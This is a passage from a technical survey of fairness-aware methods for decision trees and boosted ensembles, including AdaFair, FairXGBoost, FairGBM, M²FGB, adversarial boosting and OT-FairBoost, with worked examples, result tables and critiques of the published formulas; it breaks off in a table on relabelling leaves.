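The algorithm needs a pool of models because, as with split penalties, a small change in the fairness penalty can make a single model's gap jump past the target. Suppose the learner returns a model with a gap of 12 points and an error rate of 15% when the penalty is just below 0.2, and one with a gap of 2 points in the other direction and an error rate of 18% when it is just above 0.2. No penalty gives a gap of 5 points. But choosing between the two models at random with equal probability gives a gap of (12 − 2)/2 = 5 points and an error rate of 16.5%, because a randomized classifier's rates are the averages of its members' rates.

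Identical applicants can get different answers, as they can when a forest draws one tree at random, and a refusal is awkward to explain when another model in the pool would have approved the same person. Letting the models vote instead could bring back the gap between groups. *FIFA* (2022), a study of fairness on imbalanced data, notes that the lender must store all the intermediate models to make predictions. If each model is a forest of 500 trees, even 50 rounds produce 25,000 trees.

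The grid-search variant returns one ordinary model. The lender tries a range of fixed penalties, trains one model for each and picks the one with the best combination of accuracy and fairness. For demographic parity with two groups, a single number describes the adjustment. If the penalty for approving someone in group a rises by d, the penalty for approving someone in group b falls by d times the size of a divided by the size of b. When group a has 80% of the people, raising its penalty by 0.1 lowers group b's by 0.4.

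Grid search becomes impractical with more groups or more constraints. With 20 values for each number, demographic parity requires training 20 models for two groups and 8,000 for four, while equalized odds requires 400 for two groups and 64 million for four. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments with two groups, grid search sometimes failed to reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but it performed almost as well as the pool on new data. For a lender with one yes/no sensitive attribute, grid search is usually the better choice because it produces a single model, which is much easier to store, explain and audit.

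### AdaFair: reweighting between boosting rounds

Boosting already trains a model many times, so it can adjust the weights along the way instead of restarting. To AdaBoost's usual extra weight for people whom the latest tree got wrong, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019), in *AdaFair*, add a further increase for the group that the ensemble is treating worse. The new weight of a misclassified person is

new weight ∝ old weight · exp(α · confidence) · (1 + u)

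Here α is larger for more accurate trees, and confidence is how sure the tree was of its wrong answer. The fairness term u is the gap in false negative rates for people whose true label is positive and who belong to the group with the higher false negative rate. For people whose true label is negative and who belong to the group with the higher false positive rate, u is the gap in false positive rates. For everyone else, u is zero.

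Suppose the latest tree is wrong about 30% of the weighted cases, so that α is 0.42, and the ensemble so far misses 40% of high-earning women but only 15% of high-earning men. A high-earning man whom the tree confidently misclassified has his weight multiplied by 1.53. A woman in the same position has hers multiplied by 1.53 × 1.25 = 1.91. (As printed, the formulas give the extra weight to the group with the lower error rate. The text makes clear that the opposite is intended.)

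The gap of the whole ensemble so far determines u. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi used only the latest tree's gap instead, the equalized odds measure, which adds the gaps in the two error rates, rose by 52 points on Adult, 45 on a larger census dataset (KDD), and 15 on both COMPAS and data from a bank's marketing campaign. Each tree has a single split, so its gap varies widely from round to round, and so do the weights. The ensemble's gap changes more smoothly, which lets the weights stabilize.

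After 200 rounds, AdaFair keeps only the first θ trees, where θ minimises the sum of the equalized odds measure and the balanced error. The balanced error is the average of the error rate on examples whose true label is positive and the error rate on those whose true label is negative. On the KDD data, a constant classifier has an error rate of 6% but a balanced error of 50%, so this criterion does not favour it.

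On the KDD data, AdaFair found over 80% of the high earners in both groups and had an equalized odds measure of 2 points, compared with 28 for AdaBoost. An earlier method by Krasanakis and colleagues was equally fair but found fewer than 20% of the high earners. On Adult, AdaFair's true positive rate was higher than that method's by 29 points for women and 22 points for men, but its equalized odds measure was 3 points worse. On COMPAS, where the two outcomes are about equally common, AdaFair had no clear advantage.

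These are strong results on imbalanced data, but much of the lead in true positive rates comes from the choice of θ. When Iosifidis and Ntoutsi repeated the experiments with ordinary error instead of balanced error, AdaFair's true positive rate was 15 to 18 points lower on Adult and 56 points lower on the bank data. Its lead over the best rival fair method on the bank data was only 33 points, so with ordinary error it would have had a lower true positive rate than that rival. The rivals minimised ordinary error and might have caught up if they had aimed for balanced error, as AdaFair did. The low equalized odds measure is better evidence for the reweighting itself, since AdaFair achieved it with either kind of error.

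*Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (Iosifidis, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2022) extended AdaFair to equal opportunity and demographic parity. The rule for demographic parity is questionable because it gives extra weight to every misclassified member of the group with the lower approval rate. If that group is women, the women whom the tree wrongly approved also get extra weight, which teaches the next tree to refuse them and widens the gap. The reductions approach instead lowers the weight of women with negative labels. AdaFair's rule should still help when most misclassified women were wrongly refused, as is likely on the Adult dataset.

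### Searching over a learner's settings

A lender can also leave both the data and the learner alone and look for a fair model among the many that ordinary training can produce. Every learner has hyperparameters, settings that someone fixes before training, such as the number of trees and their depth. Companies routinely train hundreds of models with different settings and keep the most accurate. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, changed only the score that decides which model to keep:

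score = α · performance + (1 − α) · fairness

They tested this on over 500,000 applications to open a bank account, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They measured performance as the share of frauds caught while flagging at most 5% of honest applicants. They measured fairness by dividing the lowest false positive rate among the age groups by the highest, so 100% means predictive equality. The search covered LightGBM, random forests, single trees, logistic regression and neural networks.

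Cruz and colleagues adapted three standard search methods. Random search tries settings at random. TPE concentrates on settings similar to those that have done well. Hyperband trains many models on small subsets of the data, drops the worst two thirds and trains the rest on three times as much data, repeating this until one model is left. One version of Hyperband also adjusts α during the search, giving more weight to whichever of the two measures is lagging.

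| | Ordinary search: frauds caught | Fairness ratio | Fair search: frauds caught | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 68.1% | 45.0% | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| TPE | 68.5% | 33.7% | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Hyperband, α = 0.5 | 68.4% | 35.2% | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Hyperband, automatic α | – | – | 64.0% | 74.2% |

The figures are averages over 15 runs, on data not used in the search. With automatic α, the share of frauds the bank catches would fall by 4.4 percentage points, and its fairness ratio would more than double. Cruz and colleagues estimate that the bank would approve 411 more honest older applicants a month. The fair search needed no more training than the ordinary one, and the bank would need applicants' ages only to evaluate the models, so the fair search is an obvious first step for any company that already tunes its models.

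However, the search is a weak tool for meeting a fixed limit because it can only choose among the gaps that ordinary training happens to produce. If none is small enough, more searching may not help. Even the automatic version's average ratio was below four fifths.

Cruz and colleagues also added the exponentiated-gradient reduction, applied to single decision trees, to the list of learners. Only one of its models was among those that no other model beat on both measures. All the others were LightGBM models, as were all the models that the search finally chose. This says more about single trees than about the reduction, which could have used LightGBM as its learner. (The developers of FairGBM, a fair version of boosting, later compared their method with the reduction.)

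Other researchers keep the measures separate instead of adding them up, and return a set of models with different trade-offs. Valdivia et al. (2021) use a genetic algorithm, and Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2024), in *Fair and green hyperparameter optimization*, use Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the most promising settings from earlier results. Such a search can also reveal conflicts between kinds of fairness. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024), the random forest that most often gave similar black and white law school applicants the same decision did so partly because it rejected more people, and so more often rejected both applicants in a pair.

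### Searching over the weights

The same kind of search can choose the weights. *Optimizing fairness tradeoffs in machine learning with multiobjective meta-models* (La Cava, 2023) starts with many random sets of weights, trains a model on each, and repeatedly combines and alters the sets that give the best trade-offs. Searching for a separate weight for each of thousands of people is hard, so one version learns a small function that computes each person's weight from their sensitive attributes.

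This approach can use any measure computable from a model's predictions, even one that has no gradient and isn't a simple combination of rates. It also handles overlapping groups, such as women, people over 65 and women over 65. Agarwal and colleagues handled race and sex together with the exponentiated-gradient method by treating the four combinations as one attribute, so La Cava's criticism that the method allows only one sensitive attribute is a little harsh. But combining attributes this way gets unwieldy as their number grows. La Cava reports that the search found better sets of trade-offs than existing methods on several real datasets. Unlike the reductions approach, it is not guaranteed to come close to the best model.

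Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, tested a simpler version on random forests. Everyone with the same sensitive attributes and label gets the same weight, so with one yes/no attribute there are only four weights to find. They compared these evolved weights with equal weights and with Kamiran and Calders' formula on 11 datasets, including two on screening for depression after childbirth. When the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, evolved weights did significantly better than both alternatives on ten datasets, but when a measure based on false negative rates replaced demographic parity, they did so on only two. Kamiran and Calders' weights were not significantly better than equal weights on either fairness measure.

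The comparison favoured the evolved weights. Saini and colleagues evaluated 1,000 forests per run for each method and scored the range of trade-offs they covered. With equal weights or Kamiran and Calders' weights, the 1,000 forests differed only in their random seeds, whereas the search could vary the evolved weights to explore different trade-offs. The evolved weights could also be zero, so a search could find a forest with no fairness gap by ignoring everyone with a positive label, and that forest would improve the score. Saini and colleagues warn that models can improve on demographic parity by giving every group worse predictions.

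Evolving the weights also takes a lot of computation. Each run made 1,000 evaluations with ten-fold cross-validation, so it trained about 10,000 forests. Agarwal and colleagues' grid search would have been a more informative comparison than fixed weights, because it adjusts the same four numbers and could cover a similar range of trade-offs with a few dozen forests.

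## How do boosted trees take a fairness penalty or constraint?

To grow the next tree, a boosting program such as XGBoost needs only two numbers for each person. The gradient gives the direction in which that person's score should move, and the second derivative gives how quickly the gradient changes as the score moves. According to *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark on uncertainty in fair prediction, XGBoost can be trained on any new loss for which these two numbers can be computed. Developers can therefore add a fairness term to the loss without changing the code that grows the trees. The methods below use the sensitive attribute to compute the gradients during training but don't need it when the model makes a decision.

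### From gradients to leaves

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, give a formula for the amount that a new tree adds to the score of everyone in a leaf:

leaf value = −(sum of gradients) / (sum of second derivatives + r)

The constant r keeps leaf values small, and it is zero in the examples here. For the ordinary loss, a person's gradient is p − y and the second derivative is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of repaying and y is 1 if the person repaid and 0 otherwise.

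Take ten applicants in one leaf who all have a predicted probability of 0.5, and say that six of them repaid. The gradients are −0.5 for each of the six and +0.5 for each of the other four, so they add up to −1. The second derivatives are 0.25 each and add up to 2.5. The leaf value is 1/2.5 = +0.4, which raises everyone's probability to about 60%. (In practice the program adds only a fraction of this, often a tenth.)

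Now suppose six of the ten belong to the group the model favours, and a fairness penalty adds 0.25 to the gradient of each of them. The gradients add up to −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, the leaf value becomes −0.2 and everyone's probability falls to about 45%. The penalty also lowers the probability for the four applicants from the other group, because they share the leaf.

The penalty also changes which questions the tree asks. XGBoost scores a split with the same sums, written G for the gradients and H for the second derivatives:

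gain = ½ · [G_left² / H_left + G_right² / H_right − G² / H]

Suppose a node contains five men and five women, all with a predicted repayment probability of 0.5, and three of each repaid. A split that separates the men from the women has zero gain under the ordinary loss because both groups repaid at the same rate. If a penalty adds 0.25 to each man's gradient and subtracts 0.25 from each woman's, the gain rises to 1.25, and the new leaves have values of −0.6 for men and +1.4 for women.

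A fairness gradient favors splits that separate men from women for as long as the two groups' scores need to move in different directions. A boosted model can therefore become fairer by relying more on features that reveal a person's sex. Fair split criteria such as Kamiran's difference instead penalize these splits.

### A fixed penalty: FairXGBoost

The simplest fairness gradient comes from American Express, where Ravichandran, Khurana and colleagues (2020), in *FairXGBoost*, added a second prediction task to the loss. Each person's gradient becomes

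(p − y) + μ · (p − s)

where s is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is the same as adding a second copy of every applicant with weight μ and a made-up label. If women are the disadvantaged group, every woman's copy has the label "repaid" and every man's copy has the label "defaulted".

This aims at demographic parity, but the penalty can push predictions past the point where the groups are equal. If a man has a 60% chance of repaying, a woman has a 40% chance, and the other features reveal their sex, the penalised model predicts 0.6 / (1 + μ) for him and (0.4 + μ) / (1 + μ) for her. At μ = 0.2 both get 50%. At μ = 0.5 she gets 60% and he gets 40%, which reverses the original gap. Shilova and colleagues make the same criticism, and add that the user must know in advance which group to penalise.

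(The paper's printed formulas need care. The printed gradient has μ(s − p) where the printed objective implies μ(p − s). It pushes the scores the right way only if s is 1 for the *advantaged* group, and it comes with a second derivative of (1 − μ)p(1 − p). That is zero at μ = 1, where the leaf values would blow up. The version above has a second derivative of (1 + μ)p(1 − p) and avoids the problem.)

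Ravichandran and colleagues measured how much accuracy the model lost in bringing the lower group's rate of favourable predictions to at least 80% of the higher group's. The loss was 4.4 points on Adult, 1.0 on COMPAS and 0.5 on the bank marketing data. It was zero on a dataset of credit card defaults in Taiwan, because ordinary XGBoost already met the target. Part of the loss on Adult may be avoidable, since they tuned the number and depth of the trees without the penalty and kept those settings when they added it.

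### FairGBM: a price that responds to the gap

*FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) replaces the fixed penalty with Lagrange multipliers. Like the reductions approach, it treats training as a game in which one player fits the model and the other sets the multipliers. It is much faster because it adds only one tree between multiplier updates, whereas exponentiated gradient trains a complete model.

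Each round has two steps:

1. The tree step computes the gradient of the loss plus the priced constraints, fits a tree to it and adds the tree to the model.
2. The multiplier step measures the fairness gap of the model so far. It raises the price if the gap exceeds the tolerance and lowers it, though never below zero, if the gap is within the tolerance.

The tree step needs a gradient, and the true rates don't have one, so FairGBM replaces them with surrogates based on the ordinary loss. F is the raw score and p is the corresponding probability.

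| Rate | Who counts | Surrogate for one person | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | people whose true outcome is negative | log(1 + e^F) | p |
| False negative rate | people whose true outcome is positive | log(1 + e^−F) | p − 1 |
| Rate of positive predictions | everyone | log(1 + e^F) | p |

Write R_b for the average surrogate in group b, and let j be the group where it is highest. FairGBM has one constraint for each group, which says that R_j − R_b may be at most ε. With a multiplier λ_b for each constraint, the quantity that the tree step lowers is

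loss + Σ_b λ_b · (R_j − R_b − ε)

R_j appears in every term of the sum but cancels in group j's own term. A member of group j therefore gets the ordinary gradient plus the gradient of R_j times the sum of the other groups' multipliers. A member of any other group k gets the ordinary gradient minus λ_k times the gradient of R_k.

(The paper prints an extra factor of m − 1 in the formula for group j, where m is the number of groups. It doesn't follow from the definition of the constraint. With two groups the factor is 1 and does no harm, but with four groups it would triple the push on group j. The printed average for the false positive surrogate also divides by everyone in the group, although a false positive rate counts only people whose true outcome is negative. Anyone using FairGBM with several groups, or with groups whose outcomes differ a lot, should check what the code does.)

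Suppose a fraud model is trained on 500 older and 500 younger applicants, nearly all of them honest, and the older group has the higher false positive surrogate. An honest applicant whose predicted probability of fraud is 0.3 has an ordinary gradient of 0.3. With a multiplier of 0.2, the constraint adds 0.2 × (1,000/500) × 0.3 = 0.12 to that gradient if the applicant is older and subtracts the same amount if the applicant is younger. The gradients become 0.42 and 0.18, while the fraudsters' gradients don't change.

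Honest applicants would have these same gradients if the older ones had a weight of 1.4 and the younger ones 0.6. For constraints on error rates, FairGBM is thus equivalent to changing people's weights between trees, which AdaFair does with a heuristic. When the Lagrange multiplier exceeds 0.5, the younger applicants' weight becomes negative and new trees raise the fraud scores of honest younger applicants, so a strict constraint can close the gap without helping any older applicant.

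### Why the two steps use different rates

The multiplier step needs only a number, so it can use the true rates at a cut-off of 0.5. This matters because the surrogates can be badly misleading. Take ten honest applicants from each group:

| | Predicted probabilities of fraud | False positive rate | Average surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | two at 0.6, eight at 0.1 | 20% | 0.27 |
| Younger | ten at 0.25 | 0% | 0.29 |

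The true gap is 20 points against the older group, but the surrogate is slightly higher for the younger one. If both steps used the surrogate, training would favor the younger group. When the multiplier step uses the true rates, the multiplier keeps rising until the true gap is within the tolerance.

However, the surrogate still determines the direction of the tree step. In this example, the rising multiplier belongs to the constraint that compares the worst group with the younger applicants. Under the surrogate, the younger group is itself the worst group, so that constraint's term is zero and the multiplier has no effect. The method as printed would make no correction until the order of the groups' surrogate values changed. Such cases are presumably uncommon, given how small FairGBM's gaps were in the experiments.

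Cruz and colleagues take their theoretical guarantee from earlier work by Cotter and others on constraints without gradients. The guarantee covers a classifier that picks a random number for each decision and uses only that many trees, counting from the first. This classifier takes fewer resources than the pool of models that exponentiated gradient produces, because a boosted model already contains all its earlier versions. In their tests the complete model did about as well as the randomized one, so a lender can use all the trees and give identical applicants identical answers.

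### FairGBM's results on income and fraud

The main public test used ACSIncome, a modern version of Adult with about 1.6 million people. The task was again to predict incomes above $50,000, with equal opportunity between men and women as the constraint. The second test used bank-account applications that closely match the description of those in Cruz and colleagues' earlier hyperparameter search. The model could again block at most 5% of honest applicants, and the constraint was predictive equality between applicants under 50 and those aged 50 or over.

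An ordinary fraud model meets the 5% limit on false positives by moving the cut-off after training. Doing this with a constrained model could change the gap between groups considerably, because fairness was enforced at the original cut-off, which is 0.5 in FairGBM. Cruz and colleagues therefore made the limit a further constraint during training, which shifts the scores until a cut-off of 0.5 blocks 5% of honest applicants.

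For each method they trained 100 models, then repeatedly drew 20 at random and kept the one that scored best on validation data, with a weight of 0.75 on performance and 0.25 on fairness. A fairness of 100% means that both groups have the same error rate. Training times are given as multiples of LightGBM's, and fairness and performance are measured on new data.

| | Income: fairness | Accuracy | Time | Fraud: fairness | Frauds caught | Time |
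|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, no constraint | 74.6% | 81.1% | 1 | 66.6% | 61.1% | 1 |
| FairGBM | 99.3% | 81.7% | 2.1 | 87.5% | 65.9% | 2.4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 93.8% | 81.6% | 21.7 | – | – | – |
| Grid search | 65.8% | 81.8% | 9.6 | 98.4% | 23.7% | 14.7 |
| Random search over prices | 41.5% | 77.5% | 8.1 | 84.6% | 37.4% | 7.1 |

FairGBM is fairer than unconstrained LightGBM, and its apparent lead in accuracy comes from the selection rule, which picked LightGBM models with lower accuracy but better fairness. With a weight of 0.95 on performance, LightGBM was 82.0% accurate with a fairness of 70.8%, and FairGBM was 81.8% accurate with a fairness of 98.5%. The constraint therefore lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points while making error rates nearly equal across groups.

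The comparison on fraud is clearest at the same weight, where LightGBM caught 67.3% of frauds with a fairness of 36.0%, and FairGBM caught 66.6% with a fairness of 80.2%. The earlier hyperparameter search caught 64.0% with a fairness of 74.2%. FairGBM's figures in the table above are better than the search's on both measures, but its gain in fairness over the search is much smaller than its gain over LightGBM.

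I would put less weight on the comparison with the reductions approach.

Exponentiated gradient and grid search had only ten models per run, which may be too few for the penalty weights to settle, and grid search was less fair on the income data than LightGBM with no constraint. The running times of FairGBM and exponentiated gradient differed tenfold even though every method was allotted 100 models, so part of the difference must come from the surrounding software or from models that the count leaves out. On the fraud data, Cruz and colleagues excluded exponentiated gradient because it gives only yes/no answers, which can't be adjusted to meet a 5% limit.

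In the same test on four more census tasks, FairGBM had the best trade-off outright for employment. It tied for best with exponentiated gradient for commuting time, and with both exponentiated gradient and grid search for changes of address and public health insurance.

### Helping the worst-off group instead of closing the gap

A limit on the gap rewards a model for making the better-off group worse off. If two groups have error rates of 10% and 30%, raising the first to 30% closes the gap completely and helps nobody. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, avoid this by dropping the gap from the objective. Their boosted model minimises

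(1 − λ) · (average loss) + λ · (loss of the worst-off group)

Each group has a multiplier, and the multipliers add up to λ. After each tree, the method shifts weight towards the groups with the highest losses. With λ = 0.5 and two groups, both multipliers start at 0.25. If the groups' losses are 0.4 and 0.6 and the step size is 0.1, the method lowers the first group's multiplier by 0.02, then adds 0.01 to both to restore the total. The new values are 0.24 and 0.26, so the next tree gives slightly more weight to the second group.

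Minimising the worst group's loss does no needless harm, in that every group does at least as well as it would under any model that gives all groups the same loss. Suppose an equal-loss model gives every group a loss of 0.5. The model that minimises the worst group's loss can't leave any group above 0.5, because the equal-loss model would then have been the better choice. This proof applies only to an exact solution with all the weight on the worst group, and it concerns the smooth loss on the training data. It doesn't guarantee lower error rates on new data.

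When the goal is a high true positive rate or rate of positive predictions in the worst-off group, the approach can favor a model that approves everyone. Such a model gives every group a rate of 100%. In the experiments on true positive rates, this happened on three of the four datasets once fairness had more than half the weight in choosing the model. When the goal was the rate of positive predictions, M²FGB's chosen models approved everyone on German Credit.

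The method did better at more moderate weights. One dataset, ENEM, has the exam results of 50,000 Brazilian students in eight groups defined by race and sex. On its training data, M²FGB raised the worst group's true positive rate to almost 75%, while ordinary LightGBM never got it above 50%. On new data, FairGBM did not beat M²FGB on any of the four datasets, but the comparison used the worst group's true positive rate, which only M²FGB targets.

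Small groups limit M²FGB because a tree can easily overfit them. ENEM's smallest group had 299 students in the training data. When Pereira and colleagues used accuracy in the worst-off group as the goal, M²FGB did no better than ordinary LightGBM. M²FGB took 1.7 to 4.1 times as long to train as LightGBM, while earlier worst-group methods that train a whole model in each round took 11 to 42 times as long.

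### An adversary that guesses the group

Both FairGBM and M²FGB work with one average per group. Two groups can have the same average, or the same approval rate at one cut-off, and still have very different score distributions. To detect any such difference, Grari, Ruf and colleagues (*Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*, 2019) train a neural network, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the boosted model's score. If a good adversary can do no better than chance, the scores carry no information about the group, and demographic parity holds at every cut-off.

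Each round, the method computes two gradients for every person, one that would lower the boosted model's loss and one that would lower the adversary's. The next tree fits the first minus λ times the second, so it improves the predictions while making group membership harder to infer from the scores. The adversary then trains on the new scores. For equalized odds, it also takes the true outcome as an input, so it can detect group differences among people with the same outcome.

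The adversary must be a flexible model. A logistic regression can only learn that higher scores make one group more likely. In the earlier example, everyone in group a scores 0.5 and group b is split between 0.1 and 0.9. A logistic regression cannot tell the groups apart from these scores, but a neural network can learn that middling scores belong to group a. On COMPAS, at the same level of fairness, the boosted model was 64.5% accurate with a neural network as the adversary and 61.8% accurate with a logistic regression.

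Grari and colleagues tuned every method until one group's rate of positive predictions was about 90% of the other's. The ratio for ordinary boosting is in brackets.

| | Ordinary boosting | Adversarial boosting | Ordinary neural network | Best adversarial neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 86.8% (33%) | 84.9% | 85.3% | 83.3% |
| COMPAS | 69.1% (61%) | 64.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Credit card default | 82.9% (77%) | 82.2% | 82.1% | 81.8% |
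| Bank marketing | 90.8% (48%) | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.2% |

Adversarial boosting was at least as accurate as the fair neural networks on all four datasets, but boosting was also more accurate before the fairness requirement was added. The requirement reduced accuracy on Adult by 1.9 points for boosting and 2.0 for the neural network, while on the other three datasets boosting lost more than the network did. The results are a good reason to keep using boosted trees when fairness matters, but weak evidence that the adversary works especially well with trees.

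In the equalized odds results on COMPAS, the gap in false negative rates fell from 20 points to 2 and the gap in false positive rates fell from 12 to 1, while accuracy fell by 2.9 points. On the bank marketing data, the gap in false negative rates rose from 6 points to 7. Grari and colleagues attribute this to the small share of positive cases, about 12%.

Ravichandran and colleagues compared FairXGBoost with adversarial boosting at different fairness targets. FairXGBoost had to reach a ratio of only 80%, while the adversarial boosting figures, which they copied from Grari's paper, are for a ratio of 90%. They reported that FairXGBoost lost less accuracy on every dataset except Adult, but its easier target could account for this, so the results are weak evidence that it is the better method. The Adult result is stronger evidence for adversarial boosting, which lost less accuracy there (1.9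 points against 4.4) while meeting the stricter target.

Adversarial training is hard to get right. If the boosted model learns too quickly, its early trees build in a bias that the adversary is too weak to correct later. Grari and colleagues had to first train the adversary on an unfair model's scores, then train it for several steps per new tree. They also had to choose the settings of the trees and the adversary together.

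An invented example from the same paper shows that parity can substantially reduce accuracy even when the outcome is unrelated to the sensitive attribute. Car insurance claims depend on how aggressive and how inattentive a driver is, and neither is related to sex. The insurer sees only the driver's age, which is a clue to inattention, and the colour of the car, which is a clue to both aggressiveness and sex. An ordinary boosted model predicts claims for one sex about one and a half times as often as for the other. The fair model practically ignores colour, which brings the two rates within about 5% of each other but lowers accuracy by ten points.

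### OT-FairBoost: matching the score distributions

Shilova and colleagues compare the two groups' scores directly, so they don't need an adversary. Their penalty is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, a measure from optimal transport. For two groups of equal size, computing it means sorting each group's scores, pairing them in order, and averaging the squared differences.

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
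|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Group b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Squared difference | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The distance here is 0.09/3 = 0.03. It is zero only if the two groups have identical score distributions, in which case demographic parity holds at every cut-off.

The gradient follows from the pairing. A tiny change to one person's score z leaves the order of the scores alone, so everyone keeps the same partner. Only one term of the average changes, (z − partner)² / n, where n is the size of the person's group. Its slope is

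(2/n) · (z − partner's score)

and its second derivative is 2/n. The highest scorer in group a has a gradient of (2/3) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.13, which pushes the score down towards 0.6. The partner in group b has a gradient of −0.13, which pushes the score up towards 0.8.

If the groups differ in size, the method pairs people by percentile, so the target for someone at the 70th percentile of one group is the 70th percentile of the other. Trees complicate this because everyone in a leaf gets the same score. Moving one of several tied people up or down puts that person at the top or bottom of the tie, and those positions have different targets. At every tie, the distance therefore has one slope for upward moves and another for downward moves. Shilova and colleagues use the upward slope and show that the two converge as the groups grow.

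(Two details of the printed method need attention. To get from probabilities to raw scores, the paper multiplies both derivatives by p(1 − p). That is right for the gradient, but the second derivative needs the square of p(1 − p) plus a further term. The error mostly makes the steps smaller. The factor 1/n is more serious, because the ordinary loss is a sum over people and has no such factor. With about 17,000 people in each group and the largest λ that the experiments allowed, 20, a person 0.2 away from their partner would get a push of about 0.0001, against ordinary gradients of around 0.3. The penalty clearly did work in the experiments, so the software must scale the two parts differently.)

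The main tests used census data on 34,003 people in Tennessee. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and sex was the sensitive attribute. PR AUC measures how well the models' scores rank high earners above everyone else, and a perfect ranking gets 100. The gaps are in percentage points.

| | Demographic parity: PR AUC | Gap | Equalized odds: PR AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
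| LightGBM, no penalty | 77.3 | 18.5 | 77.3 | 22.7 |
| Grid search | 74.2 | 0.9 | 77.1 | 22.2 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 60.2 | 0.6 | 60.6 | 7.4 |
| FairGBM | – | – | 76.2 | 9.2 |
| OT-FairBoost | 75.6 | 1.4 | 77.4 | 3.1 |
| Wasserstein post-processing | 74.3 | 0.0 | – | – |

OT-FairBoost's result is more impressive for equalized odds than for demographic parity. It cut the equalized odds gap from 22.7 points to 3.1 with no measurable loss in ranking, and its gap was a third of FairGBM's. For demographic parity, its lead is small. Shilova and colleagues combined PR AUC and the gap into one score, on which OT-FairBoost got 81.4, post-processing 80.7 and grid search 80.4, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9. The post-processing method, however, needs to know each person's sex to make a prediction. Exponentiated gradient's PR AUC is low mostly because the metric scores rankings, and the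 method's yes/no answers can't rank people finely.

With ethnicity as a sensitive attribute with more than two groups, OT-FairBoost reduced the largest parity gap from 20.2 points to 4.2, while PR AUC fell only from 76.9 to 76.3. Post-processing left a gap of 7.8 points. The penalty also works for regression. When predicting crime rates in 1,994 American communities, it cut the distance between the two groups' predictions from 30.1 to 1.4, but the typical error rose from 9.0 to 13.3.

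All these figures probably make the methods look slightly better than they are, because Shilova and colleagues tried 100 random settings per method, reported the best, and describe no separate validation data for choosing it. When they fixed the other settings and raised λ, the parity gap shrank smoothly, so a lender aiming for a gap of 5 points could find a suitable λ. This is often impossible with a penalty on single splits.

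FairGBM is missing from the demographic parity columns because, according to Shilova and colleagues, it is "not designed for DP". But the FairGBM paper lists two surrogates for demographic parity, one based on positive predictions and one on negative predictions. Cruz and colleagues never tested them, because all their experiments constrain error rates. So nobody has yet compared FairGBM and OT-FairBoost on demographic parity, the definition that OT-FairBoost's penalty fits most naturally.

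The largest test used FairJob, a dataset of over a million job advertisements shown to users. The model predicts whether the user will interact with the advertisement. Each method used its default settings, with λ = 10 for OT-FairBoost.

| | PR AUC | Parity gap (points) | Ratio of the groups' rates | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, no penalty | 4.3 | 1.35 | 81.0% | 12 s |
| Grid search | 4.0 | 1.49 | 78.0% | 150 s |
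| Exponentiated gradient | 1.9 | 0.93 | 86.3% | 509 s |
| OT-FairBoost | 4.5 | 1.30 | 94.3% | 243 s |
| Wasserstein post-processing | 4.2 | 0.99 | 85.1% | 245 s |

OT-FairBoost has the best combined score, 28.03 against 27.92 for LightGBM with no penalty, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. The parity gap barely changed, from 1.35 to 1.30 points, while the ratio of the two groups' positive prediction rates improved from 81% to 94.3%. This can happen only if the model makes far more positive predictions, because the same gap is a smaller fraction of a larger rate. The gaps and ratios imply that the rates rose from roughly 7.1% and 5.8% to roughly 23% and 22%, so the model became between three and four times as likely to predict an interaction, depending on the group.

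The paper doesn't discuss this jump. It may be related to how the penalty is scaled, since a λ that works for 34,000 people may not work for a million if any of the factor 1/n remains in the software. A company with this much data should retune λ and check both groups' rates, because the ratio alone would have suggested that the penalty had solved the problem.

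## Can a trained forest be made fair by editing its leaves?

A lender can make a trained tree or forest fairer without retraining it. Kamiran and colleagues paired leaf relabelling with their fair split criteria, but it works on any trained tree.

The lender needs data that include the sensitive attribute when choosing which leaves to edit. Applying the edited tree does not require the attribute unless one of its splits uses it, whereas applying separate cut-offs for each group always does.

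### The price of a flip

For example, a tree might be trained on 1,000 past applicants, 500 men and 500 women. One leaf, labelled "accept", holds 30 men and 10 women. Of these 40 people, 22 repaid and 18 defaulted. Changing the label to "refuse" raises the number of errors in the leaf from 18 to 22, so the tree's accuracy falls by 4/1,000, or 0.4 points. Men's acceptance rate falls by 30/500, or 6 points, and women's by 10/500, or 2 points. If the tree favours men, the demographic parity gap narrows by 4 points, or 10 points for each point of accuracy lost.

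In a single tree these effects add up, because each person is in only one leaf. The lender must find the set of flips that brings the gap within the limit and loses the least accuracy. Kamiran and colleagues showed that this is a knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. The items are the leaves the lender does not flip. Each item's value is the accuracy that flipping the leaf would lose, and its weight is the amount by which flipping it would reduce the gap.

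Their algorithm solves the problem greedily. It ranks the useful flips by gap reduction per point of accuracy, makes the best one first and stops once the gap is within the limit. This can waste accuracy. Suppose the gap is 12 points, the limit is 5 and three flips would help:

| Leaf | Gap reduction (points) | Accuracy lost (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 0.9 | 6.7 |
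| C | 3 | 0.6 | 5 |

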